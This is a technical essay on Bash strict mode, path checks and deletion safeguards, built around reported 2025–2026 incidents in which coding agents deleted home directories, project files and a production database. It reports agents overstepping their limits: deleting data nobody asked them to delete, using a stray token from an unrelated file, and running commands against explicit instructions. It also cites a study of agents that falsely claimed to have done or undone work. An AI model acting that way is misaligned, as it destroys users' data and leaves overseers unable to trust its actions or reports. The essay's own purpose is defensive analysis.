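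Setting `-u` would have stopped the Mythic Society's command only in the outer shell, Bash, which would have exited before `find` started. In the inner shell it would have had no effect, because the `$1` was already gone. The agent would also have been able to read Bash's error, because the command's `2>/dev/null` was part of the quoted script and silenced only the inner shell's `rm`. But `-u` exempts `$@`, which people often use instead of `$1` in this kind of `find` command to handle several folders at once. An agent could easily do the same, and the deletion would then have run even in strict mode.

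`${VAR:?}` stops every command in the table because it tests the value when the variable is used, in whichever shell expands it. But someone has to think to add it. The programmer who wrote "Scary!" above Steam's deletion might have done so, but the agent in Bengaluru evidently believed that `$1` would hold a folder. Strict mode works without anyone having to suspect a particular variable. Neither method catches a variable that holds the wrong path.

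`--one-file-system` would not have prevented any of the deletions, but in two of them it would have spared the mounted drives. The Mythic Society's Windows drives and keyvin's backup drive were separate file systems, mounted below `/mnt` and `/media`. `rm` would have started on those two folders and skipped the drives inside them. The stricter form `--preserve-root=all` would not have protected the drives. It rejects an argument that is on a different file system from its parent, and `/media` and `/mnt` are normally ordinary folders on the main disk.

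### The dispute over exit on error

Most of the disagreement about strict mode is over `-e`. BashFAQ 105 argues that `-e` cannot work well in a shell, because a shell does its work through other programs and gets nothing back from them except an exit status. Many programs return a non-zero status when nothing is wrong. For example, `[ -d /foo ]` returns a non-zero status if the folder `/foo` doesn't exist. `-e` therefore has exceptions, such as tests in an `if` and all but the last command of a pipeline, and these exceptions vary between versions of Bash.

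The most damaging exception concerns functions, which are named groups of commands inside a script. When a script calls a function as part of a condition, Bash ignores `-e` for everything in that function. smoser (2023) demonstrates this with a function that creates a disk volume and then prints a confirmation. To handle failures, the script calls the function with `||`, which runs a second command if the first one fails, but this also switches `-e` off inside the function. When the volume command fails with "out of space", the function continues to its next line and prints that it created the volume, and the script ends with "Success" and exit status 0. If the script had called the function on a line of its own, without `||`, `-e` would have stopped the script when the volume command failed.

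As smoser notes, POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires this behavior, so the fault isn't peculiar to Bash. When a user reported a similar case on Bash's mailing list, Greg Wooledge, who runs the wiki that hosts BashFAQ 105, replied that `set -e` is "useless rubbish that should be avoided" (*set -e is not clearly documented*, 2013). He added that Bash has to implement it to comply with the standard, but nobody has to use it.

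The opposite complaint is that `-e` stops scripts that were working. In Bash, `let i++` adds one to a counter but returns a failure status if the counter was at zero, which ends a script running with `-e`. *BashFAQ/105/Answers* gives another example, in which a script reads a line from a configuration file. If the file lacks a final line break, `read` fills the variable correctly but still reports failure. `pipefail` adds intermittent failures. In `somecmd | head -n1`, `head` quits after taking the first line. If `somecmd` has more to write than the pipe can hold, the system ends it and the pipeline counts as failed. Otherwise, the pipeline succeeds.

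*What are the advantages and disadvantages of using set -u*, from the same wiki, criticizes `-u` too, arguing that it breaks correct scripts. For example, scripts often process their options with a loop that begins `while [ "$1" ]` and ends when no arguments are left. At that point `$1` is unset, so `-u` triggers an error. In Bash 4.3, though not in 4.4, even an empty list triggers the error.

Programmers who trust strict mode may also leave out explicit checks that would have caught a failure. *When Bash Scripts Bite*, from the technology blog of the trading firm Jane Street, complains that most advice on safe scripting persuades readers to paste in `set -euo pipefail` blindly. The firm had a production script that failed silently despite `-e`. *Bash Pitfalls*, a long list of common mistakes, includes the line as one of them.

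Defenders accept most of these examples but draw a different conclusion. In BashFAQ 105, the dissenting contributor rking recommends using `-e` while watching for its traps, and thinks that excluding it means giving in to "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Elz (2020), in *bash errexit shell option does not work in some cases*, attributes one set of reported failures to errors in Bash and says a correct shell would have exited, though he broadly agrees with the advice not to use the option. For `-u`, advocates argue that a script that relies on a variable being unset is fragile anyway, because the user's environment may define it. *Enable safer failure behavior* recommends `-u` and `pipefail` but warns that automatic exit is no substitute for handling errors.

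The critics are right about `-e` as a general method of error handling, but much less of their case applies to `-u`, the check for unset variables. Bash can determine with certainty whether a variable is set, but it can only apply heuristics to decide whether a non-zero status matters. GNU's manual also lists no exceptions to `-u` for conditions or for functions called from them. The remaining objection, that `-u` breaks older scripts, matters little for a command that an agent has just written and will use once.

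### Strict mode in an agent's shell tool

A harness could turn on the settings by putting `set -u` or the full line before each command. For `-e` and `pipefail`, this would matter only when a call contains more than one command, because the harness already gets the exit status of a single command. Such calls are common. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), a University of Washington analysis of how agents use the shell, found that 28.7% of Codex's Bash calls contained more than one program.

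The CLI Agent Spec, a set of design rules for command-line programs that agents use, gives an example of what can go wrong without `pipefail`. An agent requests a list of users from a service and pipes the response to `jq`, a program that extracts fields from structured data. The service returns an error because the agent has sent too many requests. `jq` finds no users in the error response, prints nothing and exits successfully, so the agent concludes that there are no users. The exact filter printed in the specification would make `jq` raise an error, but a filter that tolerates missing fields would behave as described. The specification mainly recommends that the agent check a success field in the response, since an agent can't be sure that `pipefail` is on.

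Turning on `-e` and `pipefail` for every call would also cause many needless stops. The University of Washington analysis found that Claude tends to use `grep`, `head` and `tail`. `grep`, which searches text, returns a failure status when it finds no match, but the absence of a match is often what the agent wanted to know. `head` at the end of a pipeline causes the intermittent failures described above. Codex tends to use `rg`, another search program that returns a failure status when nothing matches.

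#### Which scripts are affected

Settings made with `set` apply to the current shell. When an agent runs a user's script as a program, as in `./build.sh`, a new shell starts without them, so the script behaves as it always has. Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, explained on its mailing list in January 2025 that nested shells do not pick up `-u` because Bash does not by default export `SHELLOPTS`, the variable that records its active settings. Scripts that the agent loads into its own shell with `source` do run under the agent's settings. These include the scripts that activate a Python environment, and some versions of those scripts read variables that may be unset.

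A harness can force inheritance by exporting `SHELLOPTS`. `BASHOPTS` does the same for `failglob` and similar options, according to GNU's *Bash Variables*. Exporting `SHELLOPTS` can have unwanted effects, as it did in the case that prompted Ramey's message. A tool that installs OCaml on GitHub's build machines had put `SHELLOPTS` into the environment for one harmless option, but every other option that a script turned on then also passed to each Bash process the script started. If `-e` and `-u` were exported this way, a user's old build script could fail on a `while [ "$1" ]` loop that had worked for years, and an agent running the script might try to fix it even though nothing was wrong with it.

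A new shell doesn't inherit `-u` by default, so the option doesn't protect text that the agent passes to another shell. If an agent writes `sh -c 'rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR/"*'` and `CACHE_DIR` is unset, the single quotes stop the outer shell from expanding the variable, and the inner shell replaces it with nothing. Exporting `SHELLOPTS` wouldn't reliably prevent this, because `sh` on Debian and Ubuntu is a different program from Bash and ignores `SHELLOPTS`, and `sudo` normally removes it from the environment. The same quotation marks would have saved the Mythic Society's files, but here they move the expansion into a shell where `-u` is usually off. Writing `${CACHE_DIR:?}` instead stops the command in either shell if the variable is unset or empty.

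#### What the agent sees

With `-u`, the agent gets a message such as `DOCS: unbound variable`, which names the variable at fault. With `-e`, Bash prints nothing of its own. If the failed command was silent too, as `grep` is when it finds no match, the agent gets the output up to that point and perhaps an exit status, with no sign of where the run ended. A harness can fill the gap with a trap, a command that Bash runs on a given event:

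```
trap 'echo "stopped at: $BASH_COMMAND" >&2' ERR
```

This prints the failed command before the shell exits. Functions ignore the trap unless the harness also sets `-E`, as GNU documents.

Strict mode does not undo commands that ran before the error. Bash expands each command only when it reaches it, so if a call moves a folder on its first line and stops at an unset variable on its third, the folder stays moved. The agent needs this information before it retries the whole call.

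The effect of an unset variable in strict mode depends on how the harness runs its shell. Docker's *Shell Tool*, like Claude Code, starts a new shell for each call, so an exit ends only that call. Anthropic's Bash tool for developers keeps one session alive. If that shell is non-interactive, meaning that it takes commands from a program rather than a person at a terminal, an unset variable ends the session. The harness then has to restart it without the variables the agent had set, which makes another unset variable more likely. An interactive shell survives the error but skips only the faulty command. Given `cd "$DOCS"` and `rm -rf ./*` on separate lines, it would report an error for the first and run the second in the wrong folder. A harness with a persistent session can avoid both problems by running each call in a subshell, but any variables the call sets are then lost.

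There seems to be no public record of a coding-agent harness that turns strict mode on for its agent's commands, or of one that considered it and declined. The closest precedent is in automated builds. *All terraform configs have -euo pipefail* records that the project behind Bazel, Google's build tool, changed the commands that start its build pipelines to the form `bash -c 'set -euo pipefail; ...'`. One of those commands piped a Python program's output through two other programs, so a crash in the Python program could have gone unnoticed. The setting applies to each command but not to the scripts it starts, which would also suit a harness. However, people wrote the Bazel commands once and run them many times, so they can fix a false alarm permanently, whereas an agent constantly writes new commands and would keep triggering new false alarms.

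Theory Delta's *Error suppression patterns common in scripts will silently break your agent* lists as an open question whether `set -euo pipefail` makes agents more accurate or just shows them more errors. The answer depends largely on how an agent reacts to `$1: unbound variable`. The wiki's page on `-u` gives the usual advice for a script that the setting has broken, which is to write `${1-}` so that Bash uses an empty string when the value is missing. This is correct in an options loop, but in the Mythic Society's command it would have removed the error and brought back the deletion. A harness could look for that form in any command that deletes files, and could use its own error message to ask the agent to find the missing value before changing the syntax.

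## Deletions in 2026 where the path resolved to the wrong place

In three incidents between July and September 2026, every variable had a value and every path existed, but the agent deleted files that the user wanted to keep. GPT-5.6 deleted most of a home directory on a Mac. Claude Code deleted a 700 GB home directory and, a month later, about 48,000 files from a Windows project. Because the arguments were wrong rather than missing, the agents had no value to look for, and `set -u`, `${VAR:?}` and a test that the folder exists would not have stopped the deletions.

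### GPT-5.6 and the home directory, July 2026

`HOME` is a system variable that holds the path of the user's folder, such as `/Users/ana` on a Mac. The operating system sets it at login, and programs look in that folder for their settings. A developer who wants to test a program without those settings can point `HOME` at an empty temporary folder, run the test and delete the folder afterwards.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, deleted most of the files in Matt Shumer's home directory on 10 July, a day after the models were released. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer, founder of the start-up OthersideAI, was running Codex on a cleanup task in Ultra mode, which gives the agent a great deal of autonomy. A sub-agent, a copy of the model that handles part of a job, was reviewing the work when it reportedly "misexpanded" `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf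 /Users/mattsdevbox`.

According to the database, Shumer stopped the deletion process. But in the message Sol wrote to him afterwards, quoted in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), the model had noticed the process and ended it. Most of the files were already gone by then. Shumer advised others not to give GPT-5.6 full access on any machine that matters.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when three things came together:

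- The user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without its sandbox and without auto review, in which a second model checks risky actions.
- The model tried to override `HOME` to define a temporary directory.
- The model then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands. One likely explanation is that a temporary value for `HOME` is easy to lose. The table compares `HOME` with a new variable, `SCRATCH`, when an agent sets one of them to `/tmp/t7` and later deletes the folder that variable points to.

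| How the agent sets the value | `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"` deletes | `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| With `export`, in the same shell as the deletion | `/tmp/t7` | `/tmp/t7` |
| With `export`, in an earlier call whose shell has since closed | Nothing | The user's home directory |
| In front of a single command, as in `HOME=/tmp/t7 ./run-tests` | Nothing | The user's home directory |

The `-u` option stops the command if `SCRATCH` loses its value, because the variable is then unset. But if `HOME` loses its temporary value, it reverts to the real one, and a check for missing values can't catch the error. A sub-agent that starts its own shell would also begin with the real value, which may be what happened to Shumer.

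Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* instead describes the fault as the model accidentally clearing the variable. An empty variable would have been harmless here, because `rm -rf ""` deletes nothing.

OpenAI's explanation does not cover every deletion that users reported that week. Three days after Shumer's post, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his production database. He had asked for a small set of test data to use on his own computer. Sol produced it, ran the tests and then, according to 鹭羽, started cleaning up data without being asked. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. His account doesn't mention `HOME` or any other path, so the equivalent check would have to compare the database's address with that of the intended test database.

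### What OpenAI changed

Sottiaux announced three measures in July, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). OpenAI would update the developer message, which contains instructions the model receives before the user's request. It would also guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness.

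Codex version 0.144.5, released on the day of the statement, widened the list of deletion commands that the harness blocks by their text. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives `rm -rf $HOME` and `rm -rf ~` as examples of blocked commands, and says the new version also recognizes variants such as `rm -f -r`. Vaughan points out that such a list catches only known patterns, and treats it as a backup for the sandbox, which by default blocks writes outside the project folder. For example, the command in the incident record for Shumer's case contains the path itself, so a search for the text `$HOME` would not have matched it. Codex would have had to look up the value of `HOME` and compare it with the path in the command.

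The August measures went further. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction to Codex not to reuse system variables, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, and additional safety training for the model. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target before any deletion, and that OpenAI has closed off a way of entering full-access mode unintentionally. Neither summary specifies what Codex compares the target with, which matters because a check that the target exists would have approved `/Users/mattsdevbox`.

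The instruction about system variables is simple and addresses the cause, because a lost `SCRATCH` is a missing argument, which strict mode can catch. But nothing forces the model to follow the instruction.

Enforcing the rule in the shell takes some care. Bash can lock a variable with `readonly`, but consider a call in which the harness has added the first line:

```
readonly HOME
export HOME=/tmp/t7
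rm -rf "$HOME"
```

Bash rejects the second line with an error and keeps the real value. It then runs the third line, which deletes the user's home directory. Without the lock, these commands would have deleted only `/tmp/t7`. The refusal therefore has to stop the whole call, either through `-e` or by having the harness reject the call before any of it runs.

An agent can also delete a home directory when the path in its command is correct and `HOME` has its proper value. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from 4 August, based on a report on Codex's public bug tracker. A Windows user asked Codex to audit its old session logs. Codex wrote a Bash command that put a log file's path where Bash takes a script, so Bash tried to run the log. The first entry in the log was a copy of Codex's own instructions, which gave `rm -rf $HOME`, in backticks, as an example of a command the model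 must never run. Backticks are an older way of writing `$( )`, so Bash ran the command inside them. Vaughan suggests that the harness should check that a file in that position is a program. Checking the target of the deletion would also have worked, if the check covered commands that a script starts.

### A deletion guard tested on the home directory, August 2026

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was tired of agents filling his disk with temporary files. In *Bad news*, a thread on X, Guillemot (2026) recounts how he asked Claude Fable for a mechanism that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, to be cleared later. An agent can stay open in a terminal for a week, so Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. Guillemot told it the script felt over-complicated. Fable then started an adversarial review of its design without being asked. The review set off a safety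 classifier twice, and each time the system switched him to another model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, because a symbolic link there can point to a folder somewhere else, and a careless cleanup might delete the data in that folder. The model then tested the restriction by telling the script to delete Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted it instead of refusing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work.

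Tom's Hardware blames a "fatal variable collision", which Guillemot's thread doesn't mention. A collision occurs when two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so that setting one changes the other. It happens easily in Bash, where a variable belongs to the whole script unless a function declares it local. The following script is an illustration with invented names:

```
DIR=/tmp                       # deletion is allowed only in here

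safe_delete() {
    case "$(realpath "$1")/" in
        "$DIR"/*) rm -rf "$1" ;;
        *)        echo "refused: $1" >&2 ;;
    esac
}

for DIR in "$HOME" /usr; do    # test: the script should refuse these
    safe_delete "$DIR"
done
```

`realpath` prints a folder's absolute path with links and relative parts resolved. The `case` block deletes the folder if that path is inside `DIR` and otherwise prints a refusal. The function works correctly while `DIR` holds `/tmp`, but the test at the bottom also uses the name `DIR` for its test folder.

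1. The loop sets `DIR` to `/home/ana`, which overwrites `/tmp`.
2. `safe_delete` receives `/home/ana` and checks whether it lies inside `DIR`.
3. `DIR` is now `/home/ana` too, so the two match and `rm` deletes the folder.

The function compares each folder with itself, so everything in the test passes. At that moment it would block any deletion in `/tmp`. Guillemot found it ironic that `/tmp` was the one thing his script couldn't delete. That fits this kind of fault but doesn't prove it, since `/tmp` would have survived any failure in which the script deleted only the home directory.

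Both variables in the illustration have values and both folders exist, so strict mode has no effect. A ban on reassigning system variables doesn't help either, because `DIR` is an ordinary variable. The script makes the right check, comparing the canonical path with an allowed folder, but it stores the allowed folder where the test can overwrite it. With `readonly DIR=/tmp` on the first line, Bash would not have started the loop. Setting the limit in the harness or the sandbox is a stronger protection, because code that the agent writes cannot change it there.

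The choice of test data made the fault harmful. A throwaway folder outside `/tmp`, containing one dummy file, would have revealed the same fault without losing anything important. A guard may fail when tested, so the test should be harmless if it does.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the automatic change of model may have contributed. Fable might have written a better script or chosen a safer test, but nobody has run the same task on both models. Opus 4.8 did spot the danger of symbolic links, and Guillemot says the trouble began with the review that Fable started. Newer models have made similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship when it deleted Shumer's files, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

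Guillemot got much of his work back. Many of the files were on GitHub, and fragments of others survived in places such as session logs and extra working copies. He used Codex to piece them together.

### Links, junctions and 48,218 files, September 2026

Opus 4.8's concern about links fits the third incident fairly well. When a program opens a symbolic link, the operating system redirects it to the path stored in the link. Windows has both symbolic links and an older kind of link called a directory junction, which works only for folders. Junctions are common partly because ordinary users can create them, while creating symbolic links normally requires administrator rights or a special setting.

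When a program that deletes folders recursively reaches a link to another folder, it can either remove the link and leave the other folder alone, as `rm -r` does on Unix, or follow the link and delete the other folder's contents. `rm` can still delete those contents if the shell has already followed the link. For example, if `cache` is a link and someone runs `rm -rf cache/*`, Bash replaces `cache/*` with a list of the linked folder's contents, and `rm` deletes them.

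In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. The developer has since removed the post, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* repeats the figures. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. The agent was clearing a test environment, and a junction led from there into the live files. Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus...* adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself and that the script failed to recognize certain links on Windows.

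A script can fail in this way even if its author thought about links. The following Python function, again only an illustration, deletes everything in a folder and tries not to follow symbolic links:

```
def clear(folder):
    for item in os.scandir(folder):
        if item.is_dir() and not item.is_symlink():
            clear(item.path)
            os.rmdir(item.path)
        else:
            os.remove(item.path)
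```

Suppose the live project is in `C:\work\shop` and the test copy is in `C:\work\shop-test`. To save space, the test copy's `data` folder is a junction to `C:\work\shop\data`.

1. The agent calls `clear` on `C:\work\shop-test`, which is the right folder.
2. The function reaches `data`. Python doesn't count a junction as a symbolic link, so `is_symlink()` is false and `is_dir()` is true.
3. The function calls itself on `C:\work\shop-test\data`, and Windows passes it on to the live folder.
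4. It deletes the live files one by one, under names such as `C:\work\shop-test\data\orders.db`.

Unlike a deletion caused by an unset shell variable, this one started with a correct argument from the agent, and the path resolved to the wrong target only after the deletion function had started. Every path in step 4 begins with the name of the test copy, so a check that reads the path as text would pass them all. But the canonical path of the same file is `C:\work\shop\data\orders.db`, which is outside the test copy. The function could also have used `is_junction()`, available in Python 3.12 and later, to detect the junction and remove it without following it.

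The deletion also damaged the project's local Git data, according to Developpez.com. Git, the usual program for recording versions of code, keeps a project's history in a folder inside the project, so a runaway deletion can erase the history along with the files. A copy on another machine survives, and many readers on Reddit blamed the developer for not having one. claudenews (2026), in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, agrees that everyone should keep a remote copy but finds some of the criticism smug, because many developers don't think about junctions until one causes them a problem. The article recommends that agents refuse any folder that resolves outside the expected workspace unless the user has agreed to it. The agent told its user "I broke something" only after the files were gone (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*).

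### Where to check the path

Comparing the canonical path with an allowed folder is relevant to all three incidents, but the check works only if it runs at the right point. The table shows what each check would have done, using the illustrative scripts for the two Claude Code cases.

| Check | Codex and `$HOME` | Safe-delete test | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable has a value, target exists | No effect | No effect | No effect |
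| No reassigning of system variables | Stops the call that reassigns `HOME` | No effect: `DIR` is an ordinary variable | No effect: no variable involved |
| Harness compares the command's canonical paths with the workspace | Stops the deletion | No effect: the command only starts a script | No effect: the test copy is an allowed target |
| Same comparison for every item, at the moment of deletion | Stops the deletion | Stops the deletion | Stops it if the live files are outside the allowed folder |
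| No following of links | No effect: no link involved | No effect: no link involved | Stops at the junction |

Shumer's agent ran `rm` directly, so a harness could have read the target from the command. The other two deletions happened inside scripts, so the harness received only a request to run a program, and the paths didn't exist until the program was running. In such cases, the check on each path has to happen either in the script or in a lower layer, such as a sandbox, which applies to every program the agent starts.

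The allowed folder also needs to be narrow enough. If a user starts an agent in their home directory, that directory becomes the workspace, and `rm -rf "$HOME"` passes an "inside the workspace" test unless the rule excludes the workspace itself. In the junction example, if the user had opened the agent in `C:\work`, both the test copy and the live project would have been inside the workspace, and only a comparison with the test copy would have caught the error. The comparison must also use whole folder names, because `C:\work\shop-test` begins with `C:\work\shop` but isn't inside it.

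Temporary folders are usually outside the workspace, so a strict rule against deleting anything outside it would also have blocked the legitimate part of GPT-5.6's cleanup, and Guillemot's disk would have kept filling up. The harness could avoid this by creating the temporary folder itself, recording its canonical path and deleting the folder when the session ends. The model would then not need to repurpose `HOME` or write a cleanup command.

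## Agents that carried on after a path or a credential failed

No earlier step had failed when Codex and Claude Code deleted the wrong folders, so the agents had no error to act on. In two other incidents, a step failed before the damage and the agent carried on with something else. A tool that fails closed stops only the call it refuses, so the agent can still do the damage with a later call that works around the refusal.

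### Gemini CLI and the missing folder, July 2025

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta tried it on a folder of old coding experiments. According to Slashdot, Gupta is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and not a developer. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder and move its files to a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.

WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's written account. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. Gupta says that `mkdir` failed, but the agent treated it as successful and went on to the move:

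```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new folder should have been next to the old one, but Gupta couldn't find it. When he asked the agent to undo the move, the agent tried to fetch the files from the same missing folder. Then it told him that it had lost his data.

Gupta's explanation depends on how `move` treats its last argument. If the argument is an existing folder, Windows puts the file into it. If nothing has that name, Windows uses the argument as a new name for the file. The destination was a missing argument, and `move` fails open by giving it a different meaning. With three files, Gupta's explanation works like this:

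1. `a.txt` becomes a file called `anuraag_xyz project`.
2. `b.txt` gets the same name and replaces it.
3. `c.txt` replaces that one, so only its contents survive.

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the same explanation as an allegation. It may be wrong. Gupta wrote his analysis with the help of AI and warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works. Readers on Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces, described what the commands do when the folder `new` doesn't exist:

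| Command | Result according to readers |
|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\new` | Renames the file to `new` |
| `move a.txt ..\new\` | Moves nothing: "The system cannot find the path specified" |
| `move * ..\new`, with several files | Moves nothing: "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" |
| `mv a b ../new`, on Linux | Moves nothing: "No such file or directory" |

Readers disagreed about the third row, and one wrote that Windows creates the missing folder in that case. If the row is right, the agent's command should have failed cleanly. Another reader pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the new folder's name, and that the output in Gupta's post showed no such file. The files were gone, but nobody has established how they were lost or why `mkdir` failed.

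Running `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` straight after `mkdir` would have shown whether the folder existed. If Gupta is right that it didn't, the agent would have received an error while all the files were still in place. If it did, `dir` would have printed the folder's full path, which the agent later needed. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta similarly complained that the agent never did a "read-after-write" check, in which a program reads back what it has just written.

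The trailing backslash in the second row makes the check part of the move, because it prevents Windows from using the argument as a file name. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after comparing the two folders would have been slower but would have kept the files safe under any of the explanations.

The agent told Gupta that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, the harness blocked the search but not the shell command that was meant to move files out of that folder. A harness should apply the same limit to both, since an agent that can send files to a place it can't read can't check the result.

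### PocketOS and a token meant for something else, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings, and keeps its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The task was a routine one in staging, a copy of the service for testing changes before they reach production, the version that customers use. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

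1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Credentials are the passwords or keys that give a program access to a service.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes whoever presents it to send requests to Railway's programming interface. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
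4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's identifier.

The volume held the production database. Railway deleted it and its backups in nine seconds, and the most recent backup that Crane could still use was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Crane were in contact.

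When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that a chatbot's account of its own actions can be unreliable. The model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the session, so it may be plausible without giving the real cause. But Railway has confirmed the rest, including the stray token and the call to `volumeDelete`.

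#### The guess, the token and the interface

The volume identifier was a wrong argument. It referred to a real volume, but deleting that volume affected more than staging. The identifier begins `3d2c42fb` and doesn't show what the volume contains, so a person reading the command couldn't have spotted the mistake either. The agent needed to look up the volume's details before deleting it. Even if the agent had guessed correctly, it would have deleted a staging database without permission.

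This mistake led to a loss because the token could delete volumes. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know it allowed this. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

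The narrower tokens might not have helped, though. They limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. If he needed to manage web addresses in production, he would naturally have chosen a token for the production environment, which could presumably still have deleted the production volume. A token restricted to managing web addresses could not have.

The interface carried out the deletion immediately. Volumes deleted on Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, but this protection did not cover requests through the API. Another customer had found this out eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database service that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same path. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one but picked the wrong one, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.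 The post mentions neither an agent nor a stray token, so this case helps to separate the interface's fault from the other two.

| Safeguard | PocketOS, 24 April | antjanlaban, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up which environments use the volume | Would probably have revealed the mistake | No effect: both volumes belonged to the same service |
| Token restricted to web addresses | Railway refuses the call | No effect: the customer needed to delete a volume |
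| Typing the volume's name to confirm | Works only if a person has to type it | Might have prompted a second look |
| 48-hour delay | The owner can cancel | The owner can cancel |

Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. An agent can easily type a volume's name or add `confirm=true` to a request. But waiting for a person to confirm would also hold up automated scripts that use the same interface, and Abdelwahab points out that these scripts rely on Railway carrying out any authenticated request. Railway chose to delay deletion instead, which lets the scripts run as before. It now keeps volumes for 48 hours after any deletion, including one through the API, and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

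#### Instructions that did not stop the agent

PocketOS already had written rules against this. According to the agent's reply, one was never to guess, and another prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. The agent broke the first rule by guessing. Taken literally, the second rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company.

Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. The harness had failed to enforce its own limit. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to be in the token system and the code that handles deletions.

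### What bug reports show about agents' reactions to failure

Abdelwahab writes, without giving figures, that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for a pattern in public bug reports.

They collected 16,586 reports from the GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on whether each report described a safety problem, which left 789. The first author and two trained annotators read the remaining reports and confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They discarded setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had no effect on anyone's system.

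For each report, the researchers recorded what the user had wanted, what the agent did and how much harm followed. A report could receive several labels. Before dividing up the work, the two annotators each coded a trial set, one of 30 reports and the other of 39, and the researchers compared the results with the first author's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.93 for one annotator and 1.00 for the other.

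In 221 of the 547 reports, the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 134 it destroyed code or data, and in 100 it got around an access control. The researchers rated the harm high or critical in 326 of the reports.

They also counted what agents did in each type of task. In bug fixing, they found 155 unauthorized modifications, 76 cases of "deception" and 60 of "fabrication". Deception here means claiming to have done work without evidence of it, and fabrication means producing false evidence, such as an invented test log. Both labels describe only the output, not the model's intentions. In setup and configuration, they found another 155 unauthorized modifications, 47 destructive deletions and 32 leaks of sensitive data.

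These figures can't be turned into percentages of the 547 reports. The study classifies only 53 reports as fabrication overall, fewer than the 60 it counts in bug fixing alone, so the two counts must use different units or definitions.

One of the reports closely resembles the PocketOS case, because in both the agent responded to a failed credential by looking for another. A user asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and sent them to the service in a request, which left them in an outside company's logs. In another report, an agent changed a settings file against instructions, then said it had reversed the change when it hadn't.

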